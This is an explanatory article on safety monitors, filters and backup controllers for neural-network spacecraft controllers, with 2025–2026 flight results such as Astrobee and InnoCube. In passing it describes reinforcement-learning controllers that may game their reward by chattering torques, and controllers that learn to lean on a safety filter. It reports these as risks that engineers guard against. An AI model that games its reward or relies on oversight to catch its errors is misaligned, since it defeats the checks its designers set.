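Near another spacecraft, the safe state can be a moving one, such as an orbit that carries the craft around its neighbour at a safe distance without using its thrusters.

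### Switching or correcting

Simplex replaces the whole command, which is easy to understand and test but can be abrupt. If the monitor returns control to the network as soon as the danger has passed, the network may steer the craft straight back towards the limit, making it alternate between full thrust and full braking. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out valves and other hardware. One remedy is to leave the backup in control for a fixed time or until an operator approves the return.

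The alternative is a safety filter that changes the command only as much as necessary. Consider a craft docking with another. Let d be the distance between them, v the closing speed and a the closing acceleration. Engineers want the craft to slow down as it gets closer, so they set a speed limit that falls with distance:

v ≤ v₀ + kd

Here v₀ is the highest speed allowed at contact, and k sets how much faster the craft may go for each extra metre of distance. The margin below the limit is

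h = v₀ + kd − v

The craft obeys the limit as long as h is not negative. The filter could wait until h reached zero, but it works more smoothly if it also limits how fast h can shrink:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The constant α sets how quickly the craft may use up its margin, h. A large h may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does, so a craft that starts within the limit stays within it.

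The distance falls at the rate v and the speed rises at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −kv − a

Substituting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

a ≤ α(v₀ + kd − v) − kv

Suppose v₀ is 0.2 m/s, k is 0.01 per second and α is 0.1 per second. At a distance of 100 m, the speed limit is 1.2 m/s. The table shows what happens if the network requests an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² towards the target. Negative values mean braking.

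| Closing speed (m/s) | Margin h (m/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.15 | 0.05 | −0.0065 | −0.0065 |
| 1.20 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.012 |

The filter leaves the request unchanged at 0.5 m/s and cuts it to a fifth at 1.0 m/s. At 1.15 m/s, the craft is still below the limit, but it must brake at 0.0065 m/s² or more because the limit falls as the craft gets closer. A monitor that switched to the backup only at the limit would let the craft accelerate fully from 1.0 m/s for about three seconds and then make it brake hard.

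A larger α makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. With α at 0.5 per second, the filter would pass the whole request at 1.0 m/s and still allow a little acceleration at 1.15 m/s.

If a craft has several thrusters or limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the network's. Hobbs and colleagues also give a filter for attitude control that limits the energy of a craft's rotation. With α set to 1 per second, the rule for a single axis is

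2ωτ ≤ K − Jω²

where ω is the rate of rotation, τ the torque, J the moment of inertia and K a limit that engineers choose. The filter always allows a torque that slows the rotation, and restricts one that speeds it up more and more tightly as the craft approaches the limit. It can always find a permitted command, because applying no torque leaves the energy unchanged.

This filter would stop a faulty network from spinning the satellite too fast, but not from pointing the solar panels away from the Sun. Engineers would need another limit for that.

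### The European safety cage

Engineers have reinvented the idea under several names. ECSS traces the "safety bag" to a 1991 paper on Elektra, a railway signalling system in which a set of rules checked commands from a separate program. A 2003 study proposed the same protection for autonomous software on spacecraft. The safety cage in the European handbook can include alarms, cross-checks and physical switches as well as backup controllers.

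To design a safety cage around a learned program, engineers list the ways the program could fail and choose a response to each. The cage can block a change, for example by refusing a command to raise the pressure in a fuel pipe above its limit, or force one, such as moving away from another spacecraft. It has to stop dangerous commands without keeping the program from doing its job.

One of the handbook's examples is a network that estimates a lander's height above the Moon to time its engine firing. Firing too early wastes fuel, which the lander may be able to spare, but firing too late causes a crash. The cage could compare the network's estimate with one from a conventional algorithm that is less precise but more robust. If the two disagreed, the lander would give more weight to the conventional estimate as it got closer to the ground.

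Another example is a network that uses camera images to estimate the distance to a second spacecraft. A conventional estimator calculates a range of plausible distances from the craft's earlier motion. If the network's estimate falls outside this range, the craft can ignore the network or move away.

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, by Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, says that this and related standards specify what a monitor must achieve but not how to build one. The paper recommends writing each rule in a formal language, from which software can generate the monitor. One of its rules is that the aircraft must gain height within three seconds of a command to climb. A formal rule is easier to check than hand-written code, but it protects the craft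 only if engineers thought of the right rule.

The German LeLaR project put safety limits around its learned attitude controller, while the US Air Force ran the guardrails for its pointing network only in shadow mode.

### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Some monitors check whether a network's inputs resemble its training data, because networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. A simple version estimates how common each combination of inputs was in training and raises an alarm when the current combination is too rare. The alarm can be unnecessary, since the network may handle a new situation well, and the craft may stay safe even if the network makes a small error.

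In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the difference between unfamiliar and unsafe motion with a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart. They trained a small network to keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They ran 100 simulations for each setting, each lasting up to 20 steps. Many of the new settings produced motion very unlike the training data, yet the network still kept the pole up, so an alarm for unfamiliar motion would often have stopped it unnecessarily. The network did worse as gravity increased and for some pole lengths, but changes in mass made little difference on average.

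Conversely, a docking craft may be at a familiar distance and speed when the network gives a bad command, and a check on the network's inputs would find nothing wrong. Input checks are most useful for networks that process images, because a camera fault can ruin the network's output before the craft's motion shows any sign of trouble.

A monitor that checks inputs ten times a second also needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal inputs, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. In the docking example, a craft that followed the speed limit from 80 m away would take about 160 seconds to arrive, so the monitor would raise one or two false alarms in each approach.

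Lin and colleagues propose predicting danger directly. Their monitor predicts how close the system will come to breaking a safety limit and gives a range for the answer. After each step, it adjusts the setting that controls the width of the range:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the share of misses that engineers will accept, γ is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the last range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers δₜ, which makes the next range wider, and a run of correct predictions makes it narrower. Over time, the share of misses approaches δ, even if conditions keep changing. In tests on predicting race car collisions, the monitor caught a high proportion of dangers in good time and raised fewer false alarms than the wider ranges would have caused.

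The guarantee is much less useful for a short, critical manoeuvre. With a target of 5% misses, a step size of 0.01 and ten updates a second, it ensures only that the miss rate over a 160-second docking will stay below about 11%, and all the misses could come in the last few seconds. The method also assumes that the monitor knows the true state of the craft, so it doesn't cover errors in estimating that state, which are one of the most common problems in space.

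### Training with a safety filter

Engineers can add the filter after training or use it during training as well. Training with the filter lets the network experiment without crashing and adapt to the filter it will fly with, but the network may come to depend on it. For example, a docking network rewarded for arriving quickly can learn to request full acceleration all the way in if the filter always brakes in time. The spacecraft would then crash if the filter failed.

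In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 880 controllers in simulation. They compared four filter designs with no filter, using two learning algorithms. They also varied whether a controller lost reward when the filter intervened and whether it learned from the corrected command. They trained each combination ten times from different random starting points, then tested every controller 100 times with the filter and without it.

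They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. The best filter for learning simply switched to a backup controller at a boundary worked out in advance. Filters helped the algorithm that learns only from its own current behaviour more than the one that also reuses older experience. A well-designed reward was still essential with every filter.

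Hamilton and colleagues also tried to repeat earlier studies that had reported large benefits from safe training methods. Some of those studies had given the safe controllers easier starting positions or had tuned the settings of those controllers but not the others. Once the team made the comparisons fair, almost all the benefits disappeared.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) found that a safety override, combined with a penalty for triggering it, helped in three simulated systems: a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a small drone. The controllers choose each command and how long to wait before the next update, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the override and the penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for the cart. The cart and the drone also strayed further from their targets. The experiment removed the override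 and the penalty together, so it does not show which of them helped.

The safest approach for a spacecraft is probably to train the network with the filter, penalise it when the filter intervenes, and test the finished network with and without the filter. A network that crashes in simulation without the filter may still be fit to fly, but its safety then depends entirely on the monitor and the backup controller.

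### Wrong estimates and weak thrusters

A filter's proof assumes that the distance and speed it receives are correct. If a sensor in the docking example overestimated the distance by 10 m, the filter would still be using a distance of 10 m at contact and would allow a speed of 0.3 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The error is more dangerous if the network and the monitor share the sensor, because one fault can then cause a bad command and keep the monitor from detecting it.

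If engineers know the largest likely errors, they can build them into the limit:

v + e_v ≤ v₀ + k(d − e_d)

where e_v and e_d are the largest errors in speed and distance. With errors of up to 0.02 m/s and 10 m, the permitted speed at contact would fall to 0.08 m/s. This works as long as the errors stay within those bounds. To protect against larger ones, the monitor needs a separate sensor, or at least a check that each reading is plausible. ECSS also recommends that critical learned programs share as little hardware as possible with their safety cage.

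The filter can also require more braking than the thrusters can provide. In the docking example, a craft at the limit has to brake at kv, which is 0.012 m/s² at a speed of 1.2 m/s. The 50 kg craft described earlier can brake at only 0.01 m/s², so it could not carry out the command the formula produces. The simplest solution is an overall speed limit of 1.0 m/s, which keeps the required braking from exceeding 0.01 m/s².

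Now suppose the craft is 80 m away and moving at 1.0 m/s when its thrusters lose half their thrust. Even if a monitor commands full braking immediately, the craft will hit the target at about 0.45 m/s, more than twice the intended speed, so braking alone is no longer enough.

Engineers can allow for this failure in advance by lowering the overall speed limit to 0.5 m/s. The spacecraft could then survive the loss of half its thrust, and the approach from 80 m would take only slightly longer, about 190 seconds instead of 160. The monitor can also check that each thruster firing produces the expected acceleration, much like the rule about climbing aircraft, and break off the approach while there is still room. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) presents a direct formula for filters that rely on a backup controller and must stay within such thrust limits.

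### When there is nowhere safe to go

Safe mode and most backup controllers rely on a state in which the spacecraft can wait. A lander close to the ground has no such state. If it is falling at 10 m/s and its engine can slow it by 2 m/s every second, it needs 25 m to stop. Below that height, no backup can stop it in time. Above it, stopping helps only if the lander has enough fuel to climb away or finish the landing.

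The same problem affects docking in the last few metres, where firing the thrusters to retreat could damage the other craft. The F-16 system avoids a similar conflict by never activating during landings, because landing requires the aircraft to fly towards the ground. That is reasonable for an aircraft with a pilot, but it would leave a lander flown by a learned controller without a backup when it most needed one.

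The usual answer is a backup that can finish the task. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which escape from danger and then return control, from reversionary controllers, which take over for the rest of the job. A lander would need a reversionary controller, in effect a complete conventional landing system. It might use more fuel or land less accurately than the network, but it would have to land from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

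The handover can also be dangerous. The backup may have to turn the lander before it can fire the engine in the right direction, and the lander keeps falling while it turns. ECSS warns that a craft moving from an unsafe state to a safe one can pass through further unsafe states. Engineers therefore have to test the backup on its own and also test the handover from many points in the descent.

Mission planners can also set a height, such as 500 m, by which the network must hand over control, and let only the conventional system fly below it. This removes both the risk and the benefit of using the network in the final descent. If the network's purpose is to steer around rocks just before touchdown, there may be no backup that can do the same job, and approvers will then have to judge the network itself.

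### Too many interventions

A monitor that intervenes too often can ruin a spacecraft's mission even while keeping the craft safe. If it interrupts a telescope's pointing every few minutes, the telescope will not collect useful data. Frequent intervention also means that the backup is often controlling the craft instead of the network. In one test in *Learning When to Act*, with the time between updates fixed, the safety override acted on 80.6% of the steps in a pendulum task, so the system ended up behaving like a conventional controller.

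The F-16 system's designers treated unnecessary interventions almost as seriously as crashes. The system's requirements, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers used the results to limit the system to acting no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

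A spacecraft usually has more time to react than a fighter jet, so its monitor can often intervene earlier and more gently. A smaller safety margin and filters that correct the network's commands can both reduce disruption from the monitor, but a smaller margin leaves less room for sensor errors and weak thrusters. If the monitor still intervenes often, engineers should probably retrain the network instead of loosening the limits.

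Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can meet the requirements, because runtime assurance adds cost, complexity and new ways to fail. This is a strong objection to many learned attitude controllers, since the conventional formula that serves as their backup can already point most satellites well. In such cases, the network may be best left out unless it provides a benefit the formula cannot, such as faster turns or less engineering work for each new satellite. An experimental flight can be worthwhile without such a benefit, but the extra complexity is harder to justify on an operational mission.

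### Evidence from monitored flights

Runtime assurance lets engineers carry some evidence from one mission to another. The proof of the monitor and the backup does not depend on the network, so it remains valid when engineers retrain the network. Because the proof does depend on the spacecraft, engineers who move the same software to a heavier craft have to check the limits again, since the same thrusters will brake it more slowly.

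The monitor also needs checking. Because it is conventional software, engineers can check it with methods that do not work well on neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues cite a project that used formal methods to verify a monitor and backup for the attitude control of a CubeSat about the size of a shoebox. Engineers can also repeat the Simplex demonstration in a simulator by replacing the network with random commands. Even then, a good monitor should keep the satellite within its limits.

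A successful flight can leave the backup untested. If a network completes 300 manoeuvres and the monitor never intervenes, the intervention rate is probably below 1%, but the flight provides no evidence that the backup would have worked. Operators can test the backup by deliberately switching to it, first when the craft is steady and then during faster turns. They also have to test it from the states in which a failing network would leave the craft, because a backup that works from a steady start may fail from a fast spin.

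These tests would still not show that the network and the backup fail independently. In the earlier example, the network needs rescuing in 1% of manoeuvres and the backup fails in 1% of rescues, so independent failures would put the craft in danger once in 10,000 manoeuvres. If a tenth of the rescues follow a sensor fault that also disables the backup, the rate rises to about once in 900. Deliberate switches with healthy sensors would never reveal this shared weakness, so engineers also have to simulate sensor and thruster faults while the network is in control.

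## Neural networks that steer spacecraft, 2025 and 2026

Neural networks began to steer vehicles in orbit in 2025. In February, a network helped plan the movements of a robot inside the International Space Station. In May, another network controlled the same kind of robot directly, and in October a network turned a satellite. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced its own satellite flight in July 2026. All these networks had learned from simulations, so each flight also tested how well that training carried over to real conditions.

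### Two trials inside the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 cm wide, that moves around the International Space Station by blowing cabin air through its thrusters. A first test on it carries little risk because astronauts can pick it up if something goes wrong.

In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used a neural network only to give a conventional path-planning program, called a solver, a better first guess. The solver normally starts from a rough guess, usually a straight line, and improves it step by step until the path respects limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. The network received 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle, and returned 76 describing a smooth motion and the forces needed to produce it. The team trained it on about 13,000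 paths that the solver had already worked out.

On 13 February 2025, the team ran each test on the station twice, once with the network's guess and once without. The obstacles existed only in software.

| Movement | Solver steps without the network | Solver steps with the network |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 2,096 (8.3 s) | 2,357 (8.9 s) |
| With rotation | 634 (2.6 s) | 254 (1.1 s) |
| Around an obstacle like those in training | 4,182 (14.3 s) | 2,106 (7.0 s) |
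| Around an unfamiliar obstacle | 2,855 (11.2 s) | 3,065 (12.7 s) |

When the obstacles were unfamiliar, most of the network's guessed paths went straight through them, and the solver had to repair the paths. This distribution shift added only about a second and a half because the solver determined the final path. The network's role was much like that of an anomaly detector on the ground, except that a program, not an engineer, checked its output.

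The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its network much more authority. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight on 27 May 2025 in which a network replaced the Astrobee robot's normal controller. The network received the robot's speed, rate of rotation, and errors in position and orientation, and it commanded force and torque. Conventional software still estimated where the robot was and divided the force among the thrusters. The team had trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, varying the goals and the robot's mass.

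Astrobee made eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. It left its dock, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and then tried to dock again. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error passed a preset threshold, the robot's software switched to the normal controller, which held the robot in place. The team could not establish the cause but suspects that the robot's estimate of its position was wrong. An operator ordered a second attempt, and the network docked the robot while the signal to the ground was lost.

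The failed docking is the most useful part of the test for judging safeguards, because a backup took over after an unplanned failure. The handover was easy, though, because Astrobee could safely stay where it was.

The network also controlled the robot less accurately than the normal controller. During undocking, Astrobee drifted further off course but stayed within its tolerances. Chapin and colleagues compared the flight with a simulation of the normal controller, so real conditions may explain part of the difference. But the network was also less accurate when both controllers ran in simulation. Engineers are expected to be able to develop new behaviours this way in minutes to hours, but the flight did not test this because Astrobee could already make all these movements.

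### The LeLaR network

The satellite flight took place on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg CubeSat about the size of a shoebox that launched on 14 January 2025. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built it mainly to test an experimental battery and wireless connections between components. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeLaR* how they added a learned attitude controller. Their project began after the satellite's design was complete, so the network had to work with the existing sensors, three reaction wheels and a 40 MHz microcontroller.

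Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers:

- the errors in orientation and rate of rotation, now and one second earlier (14 numbers)
- the speeds of the wheels and how far they are from their preferred speeds, now and one second earlier (12)
- the network's last three commands (3)
- measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and values calculated from them (10)

Two snapshots and the last commands show how the satellite has just responded, so the network can adjust if, for example, a wheel is weaker than expected. The network has three hidden layers of 64 units and about 11,000 weights. It returns three numbers between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a torque for each wheel. Each calculation takes 38 milliseconds, well within the one second available.

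The team originally planned to control only the wheels. Before launch, it learned that the wheels are unreliable below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), so it added a second part to the network, which would use InnoCube's magnetic coils to keep them near 500 rpm. That takes more than half an hour, but in the first months the team could run tests only while the satellite was in contact with the ground, for at most about 12 minutes at a time. The team therefore flew only the part that controls the wheels.

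### Reward and simulation

During training, the network earned a reward for every simulated second. The version that made most of the flights used these values:

| Situation | Reward before penalties |
|---|---|
| Within about 1° of the target | Up to 21, depending on how small the error is and how slowly the satellite is rotating |
| Further away but getting closer | Up to 1 (for example, 0.12 at 90° and 0.78 at 30°) |
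| Moving away, but by less than in the previous second | About −0.9 |
| Moving away by as much or more | Between −2 and −1 |

One part of the reward applies only within the last degree:

1 / (100,000e + 0.1), where e = 1 − cos(θ/2)

and θ is the pointing error. It is worth 0.26 at an error of 1°, 0.95 at 0.5° and 7.2 at 0.1°. Without a term like this, the network would earn almost as much by staying half a degree off as by removing the error.

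The team subtracted penalties from the reward for fast rotation and for sudden changes in torque. The second penalty guards against reward hacking, in which a network earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The team worried that the network would control the spacecraft's rate of rotation by switching the wheels between strong torques in opposite directions.

The team also used domain randomisation, which means changing the simulated satellite from one run to the next. A network trained this way cannot rely on the exact properties of one simulated satellite, so it is more likely to cope with the real one. The team varied the moment of inertia by up to 15% on each axis, and also varied the orbit. To make the sensor errors realistic, they recorded gyroscope and magnetometer readings on a ground copy of InnoCube as it warmed up in a vacuum chamber, then made the simulated errors 20%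 larger.

InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's field kept twisting it. The team planned to cancel this with two sets of coils, and one of the training variations let the simulated cancellation be wrong by up to 25%. That variation turned out to matter because, for safety reasons, the team could use only one set, which could supply about 0.35 units of the 0.46 needed on one axis. The shortfall of about 24% was just inside the range the network had trained on.

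### New limits and retraining

InnoCube's software included a safety cage like those described in the European machine learning handbook. The team tightened the cage's limits shortly after launch, before the first test.

| Quantity | What the hardware allows | First flight | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wheel speed | 336 rpm per second | 50 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
| Wheel speed | 16,400 rpm | 1,000 rpm (500 for roll) | 1,500 rpm (700 for roll) |
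| Rotation of the satellite | No set limit | 20° per second | 20° per second |

The software capped torque and wheel speed commands. The cap on wheel speed also limits how fast the wheels can spin the satellite. If InnoCube starts at rest, a wheel at 1,500 rpm turns it at about 12° per second. The satellite is long and thin, so it rolls about its long axis much more easily, and 700 rpm is enough to roll it at about 24° per second. Even random commands could not make it spin much faster than this.

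A separate monitor checked the satellite's rotation and other measurements. If it found a value outside the limits, it would turn the network off and leave the satellite idle until operators reset it. No backup controller would take over. InnoCube did not need one for these tests because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates power even while tumbling, but a satellite that has to point its panels at the Sun would need one.

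The first version of the network was trained without a limit on rotation speed, so the spacecraft might have exceeded 20° per second during a large turn and triggered a shutdown. The team trained the network further with the new limits and added a steep penalty above 10° per second. This took another billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight. Engineers can usually add a speed limit to a conventional controller by changing a few lines of code, but here they had to produce a new network, and earlier test results did not automatically apply to it.

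### The flights in October and December 2025

In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the original network turned InnoCube through about 149° and settled in 114 seconds. The retrained version was not yet ready. Djebko and colleagues count a turn as settled when the error on every axis stays below 1° for at least 15 seconds. During the remaining 276 seconds of the recording, the error never exceeded 0.7° on any axis. The network achieved this even though it had never trained with such tight limits on the wheels, which made the satellite behave differently from the simulator.

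The retrained network flew in December, and the wheels had further faults that the simulator did not include. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and the delay differed between wheels. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stuck and then jumped. Its measured speed could also jump by 185 rpm when its real speed had not changed. The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because it wanted to see whether the network could handle faults it had not been trained on.

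On 17 December, the network made six identical turns of 120°, after a smaller one to reach the starting position. The team then simulated the same turns.

| | Simulator | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to settle | 37 s | 69 s |
| Range | 36–38 s | 44–96 s |
| Largest error after settling | 0.8° | 0.9° |

The simulation-to-reality gap hardly affected the final accuracy, but it nearly doubled the settling time and made that time much harder to predict. This would matter for a satellite like CogniSAT-6, which has only about 70 seconds to look ahead, analyse a picture and turn back, but not for one that turns a few times a day.

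Feedback, rather than learning, partly explains how the controller bridged the gap. Any controller that measures the error every second and corrects it can tolerate, to some extent, a wheel that responds late or weakly. Comparing the learned controller with InnoCube's conventional one better shows what learning added.

### Was the network better than the formula?

InnoCube normally uses a version of the textbook law for attitude control. The team gave both controllers the same two lists of turns.

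| Test | Network: turns settled within 1° | Conventional controller: turns settled within 1° | Limit at which every conventional turn settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One initial turn and six identical ones | 7 of 7, in 44–96 s | 3 of 7, in 66–74 s | 1.8° |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6, in 52–124 s | 2 of 6, in 78–134 s | 2.0° |

The network was clearly more accurate, succeeding in 13 of 13 attempts, while the conventional controller succeeded in 5 of 13. But InnoCube's main mission never required the satellite to point more accurately than to within 17°, and nobody had tried hard to make the conventional controller accurate. Djebko and colleagues present that controller's results as a reference, not as a direct comparison.

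Most of the conventional controller's error was in roll, and the published settings suggest a simple explanation. For a small roll error θ, in radians, the controller asks for a torque of about 0.0008 × θ/2 newton-metres. In the team's simulator, the smallest torque a wheel can produce is 0.000015 newton-metres. The controller therefore asks for too little torque to move the wheel whenever θ is below

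2 × 0.000015 / 0.0008 ≈ 0.038 radians, or about 2°

The same calculation gives about 0.4° for the other two axes, where the controller pushes about five times as hard. Both figures are close to many of the errors seen in orbit. If this explanation is right, engineers could remove much of the network's advantage by making the controller push harder in roll, or by adding a term that increases the torque for as long as an error lasts. Nobody has flown a controller with either change, so the tests do not show that a network can point InnoCube better than a well-tuned formula.

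The network also changed its torques more abruptly than the conventional controller did. This caused no trouble in these short tests, but could wear out the wheels over years of use.

If each turn counts as an independent trial, thirteen successes with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the failure rate. The evidence is weaker than that because all thirteen turns came from two sessions of at most 15 minutes each.

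### What InnoCube could not test

The flights did not test absolute pointing, or pointing at a real target such as a star or a ground station. InnoCube has no star tracker, and its other sensors could not give a continuous, accurate orientation, so the team relied on the gyroscopes alone. Before most turns, the software defined the satellite's current orientation as, for example, 120° from the target, and the network then turned the satellite to remove that difference.

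Nothing on board could detect the gyroscopes' growing errors. In the team's simulator, the typical gyroscope bias was between 0.014° and 0.098° per second, depending on the axis. At the lower figure, the satellite would drift by 1.4° in 100 seconds while its measurements showed it on target. The real drift was probably smaller, because the team had calibrated the gyroscopes in orbit. Even so, the "less than 1°" figure is the pointing error measured by the satellite's sensors, not its true pointing error. The comparison between the two controllers is less affected, since both used the same kind of measurement.

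The flights also did not include long runs. A satellite in normal use has to hold its orientation for months and repeatedly slow its wheels. The part of the network designed to slow the wheels with the coils has not yet flown, and the team says that is the next step. The safety cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test its automatic shutdown.

### The Air Force flights

AFRL first tested a learned controller in shadow mode, in which it could not control the satellite. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a network that chose among three actions for a CubeSat called LIME: drift, point the solar panels at the Sun, or slow the reaction wheels. It was trained in simulation, with rewards for keeping the satellite working for six months without draining the battery or pushing the wheels to their maximum speed. The team then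 ran it in shadow mode on the real satellite.

Whitney and Melville set out six phases for building trust and completed the first four:

1. Train and test the network in a simulation of the satellite.
2. Examine its choices, for example by mapping which action it picks at each combination of battery charge and wheel speed.
3. Run it on a copy of the satellite's hardware on the ground.
4. Run it on the satellite without control.
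5. Let it recommend actions that a person approves.
6. Let it act alone, within types of action that a person has approved in advance.

On 28 July 2026, AFRL announced that a different team had given a neural network actual control of a satellite's orientation. According to AFRL (2026), the team trained the network by reinforcement learning, tested it in simulations and a laboratory, and uploaded it to a CubeSat. Within a single orbit, the network reached its objective and avoided hazardous conditions without human intervention.

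The satellite also carried two kinds of safeguard. Watchdogs detect situations that engineers have not verified and are meant to switch to a backup system. Guardrails check the satellite's state and the network's commands, and intervene near a safety limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* describes earlier AFRL research in which a similar layer sat between the network and the spacecraft and changed any unsafe command. On the CubeSat, both safeguards ran in shadow mode, so they could not intervene.

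The flight is better evidence about the network because the guardrails did not correct its commands. If they had, nobody could tell from the satellite's behaviour alone whether the network would have succeeded without them. But the flight provides much less evidence about the safeguards. Engineers can use the recordings to count false alarms and check whether the guardrails would have reacted to any bad commands, but not to learn whether the backup would have taken over smoothly or how the satellite would have moved after a correction. If the network made no dangerous mistakes, they also cannot learn whether the safeguards would have caught one.

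In its announcement, AFRL said that the network steered the satellite precisely, but gave no figures for its pointing error. AFRL also left out the satellite's name, the number of turns, the objective, the hazards, how often the safeguards would have intervened, and what would have protected the satellite if the network had failed. Without these details, outsiders cannot compare the flight with LeLaR.

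*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, the paper about a network that chose where a CubeSat should point, probably describes the same flight. Its figure of 5° is the typical difference between predicted and actual orientation, so it can't be compared with LeLaR's pointing error of less than 1°. If it is the same flight, the network apparently chose the direction and conventional software made the turn. This would be a smaller step than LeLaR's direct control of the wheels, because the conventional software could still keep the satellite stable if the network chose a bad direction.

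### Shield AI and Sedaro

In August 2026, the defence company Shield AI, the simulation company Sedaro and the satellite operator NOVI announced a flight of Hivemind, software that Shield AI had previously used to fly aircraft. Shield AI (2026) reports that Hivemind ran on a NOVI satellite, which led a group of six in which the other five were simulated. Hivemind balanced requests for pictures against battery charge, pointing and the condition of the satellites. In 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 of Hivemind's commands, about one every eight minutes.

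Sedaro's SAFE software had to approve each command first. Sedaro had flown SAFE before on a NOVI satellite, and its announcement of that flight describes the software as powered by a simulator. This resembles the monitors described earlier, which predict a command's effects before allowing it. In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's onboard simulators raised the success rate of attempts to start a contact through the Iridium satellite network by 8 percentage points, though the announcement does not give the starting rate.

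Neither company says which parts of the software, if any, were trained on data. Shield AI calls Hivemind an "AI pilot", but a hand-written planner could do the work the company describes, and CASPER did similar work on Earth Observing-1 from 2004. The flight is therefore evidence for autonomous planning with an onboard check, but not necessarily for machine learning. The number of commands that SAFE rejected would be more informative than the 189 it approved. The check made no difference on this flight if SAFE rejected none, whereas hundreds of rejections would mean that Hivemind often proposed commands the satellite should not carry out.

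### Competing claims to be first

Several of these teams claim a first, and their claims differ mainly in what they count as control and as a spacecraft.

| Flight | Learned part | Conventional part | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee, February 2025 | First guess at a path | Path solver and controller | First control based on machine learning in the station's microgravity, and for a free-flying robot |
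| Astrobee, May 2025 | Force and torque | Position estimate, division of force among thrusters, backup controller | First control of a free-flying robot in space by reinforcement learning |
| InnoCube, October 2025 | Torque of three wheels | Orientation estimate, safety cage | First AI-based attitude controller in orbit |
| AFRL CubeSat, announced July 2026 | Control of orientation, perhaps only the choice of where to point | Unpublished | None |
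| NOVI satellite, announced August 2026 | Unpublished | Includes an onboard simulator | First flight of Hivemind in orbit |

The two Astrobee claims are compatible only if "control" has a broad meaning in the first, because the network behind it never commanded the robot. Djebko and colleagues write that nobody had successfully tested AI-based attitude control in orbit before their LeLaR test. But the Naval Research Laboratory's network had controlled Astrobee's orientation five months earlier, and Chapin and colleagues describe Astrobee as a robotic spacecraft. The LeLaR claim holds for satellites in open space, where there is no air and nobody can catch a craft that goes wrong. HOPAS has no competing claim because its learned controller never ran in closed loop in orbit.

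Some news coverage claimed more than AFRL did. The Russian article *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* ("US military hands control of a satellite to AI in orbit for the first time"; Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the network ran the whole bus, including power, communications and temperature. AFRL's announcement mentions control only of the satellite's orientation.

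### Docking in simulation

Docking is much harder to learn than turning. The craft has to control its position as well as its orientation, and a mistake can damage both spacecraft. Two studies from 2026 tested learned docking in simulation.

In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a network to dock a small refuelling craft while obeying 17 limits, such as approaching within a cone and slowing down as it got closer. When the network broke a limit in training, the simulator could end the run, with a probability that depended on how badly the limit was broken. For example, if each second outside the cone has a 20% chance of ending the run, a network that stays outside for five seconds has a 33% chance of continuing to the dock and earning the reward there. The simulator enforced the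 limits gradually over the first half of training so that the network could first learn roughly how to dock.

The conventional controller used for comparison was a linear quadratic regulator, which keeps the spacecraft near a planned path by balancing its deviations from that path against the effort of correcting them.

| | Learned network | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Successful dockings | 78.7% (± 21.1 points) | 100% |
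| Steps that broke a limit | About 11% | 33.1% |

The 11% figure is calculated from the reported result that the network broke limits a third as often as the conventional controller. Neither controller would be acceptable for a real docking. The conventional one always arrived but often broke limits on the way, while the network still broke them on about one step in nine and missed about one docking in five. The wide spread in the network's success rate is also a problem, particularly if it means that retraining the network can produce a much worse one.

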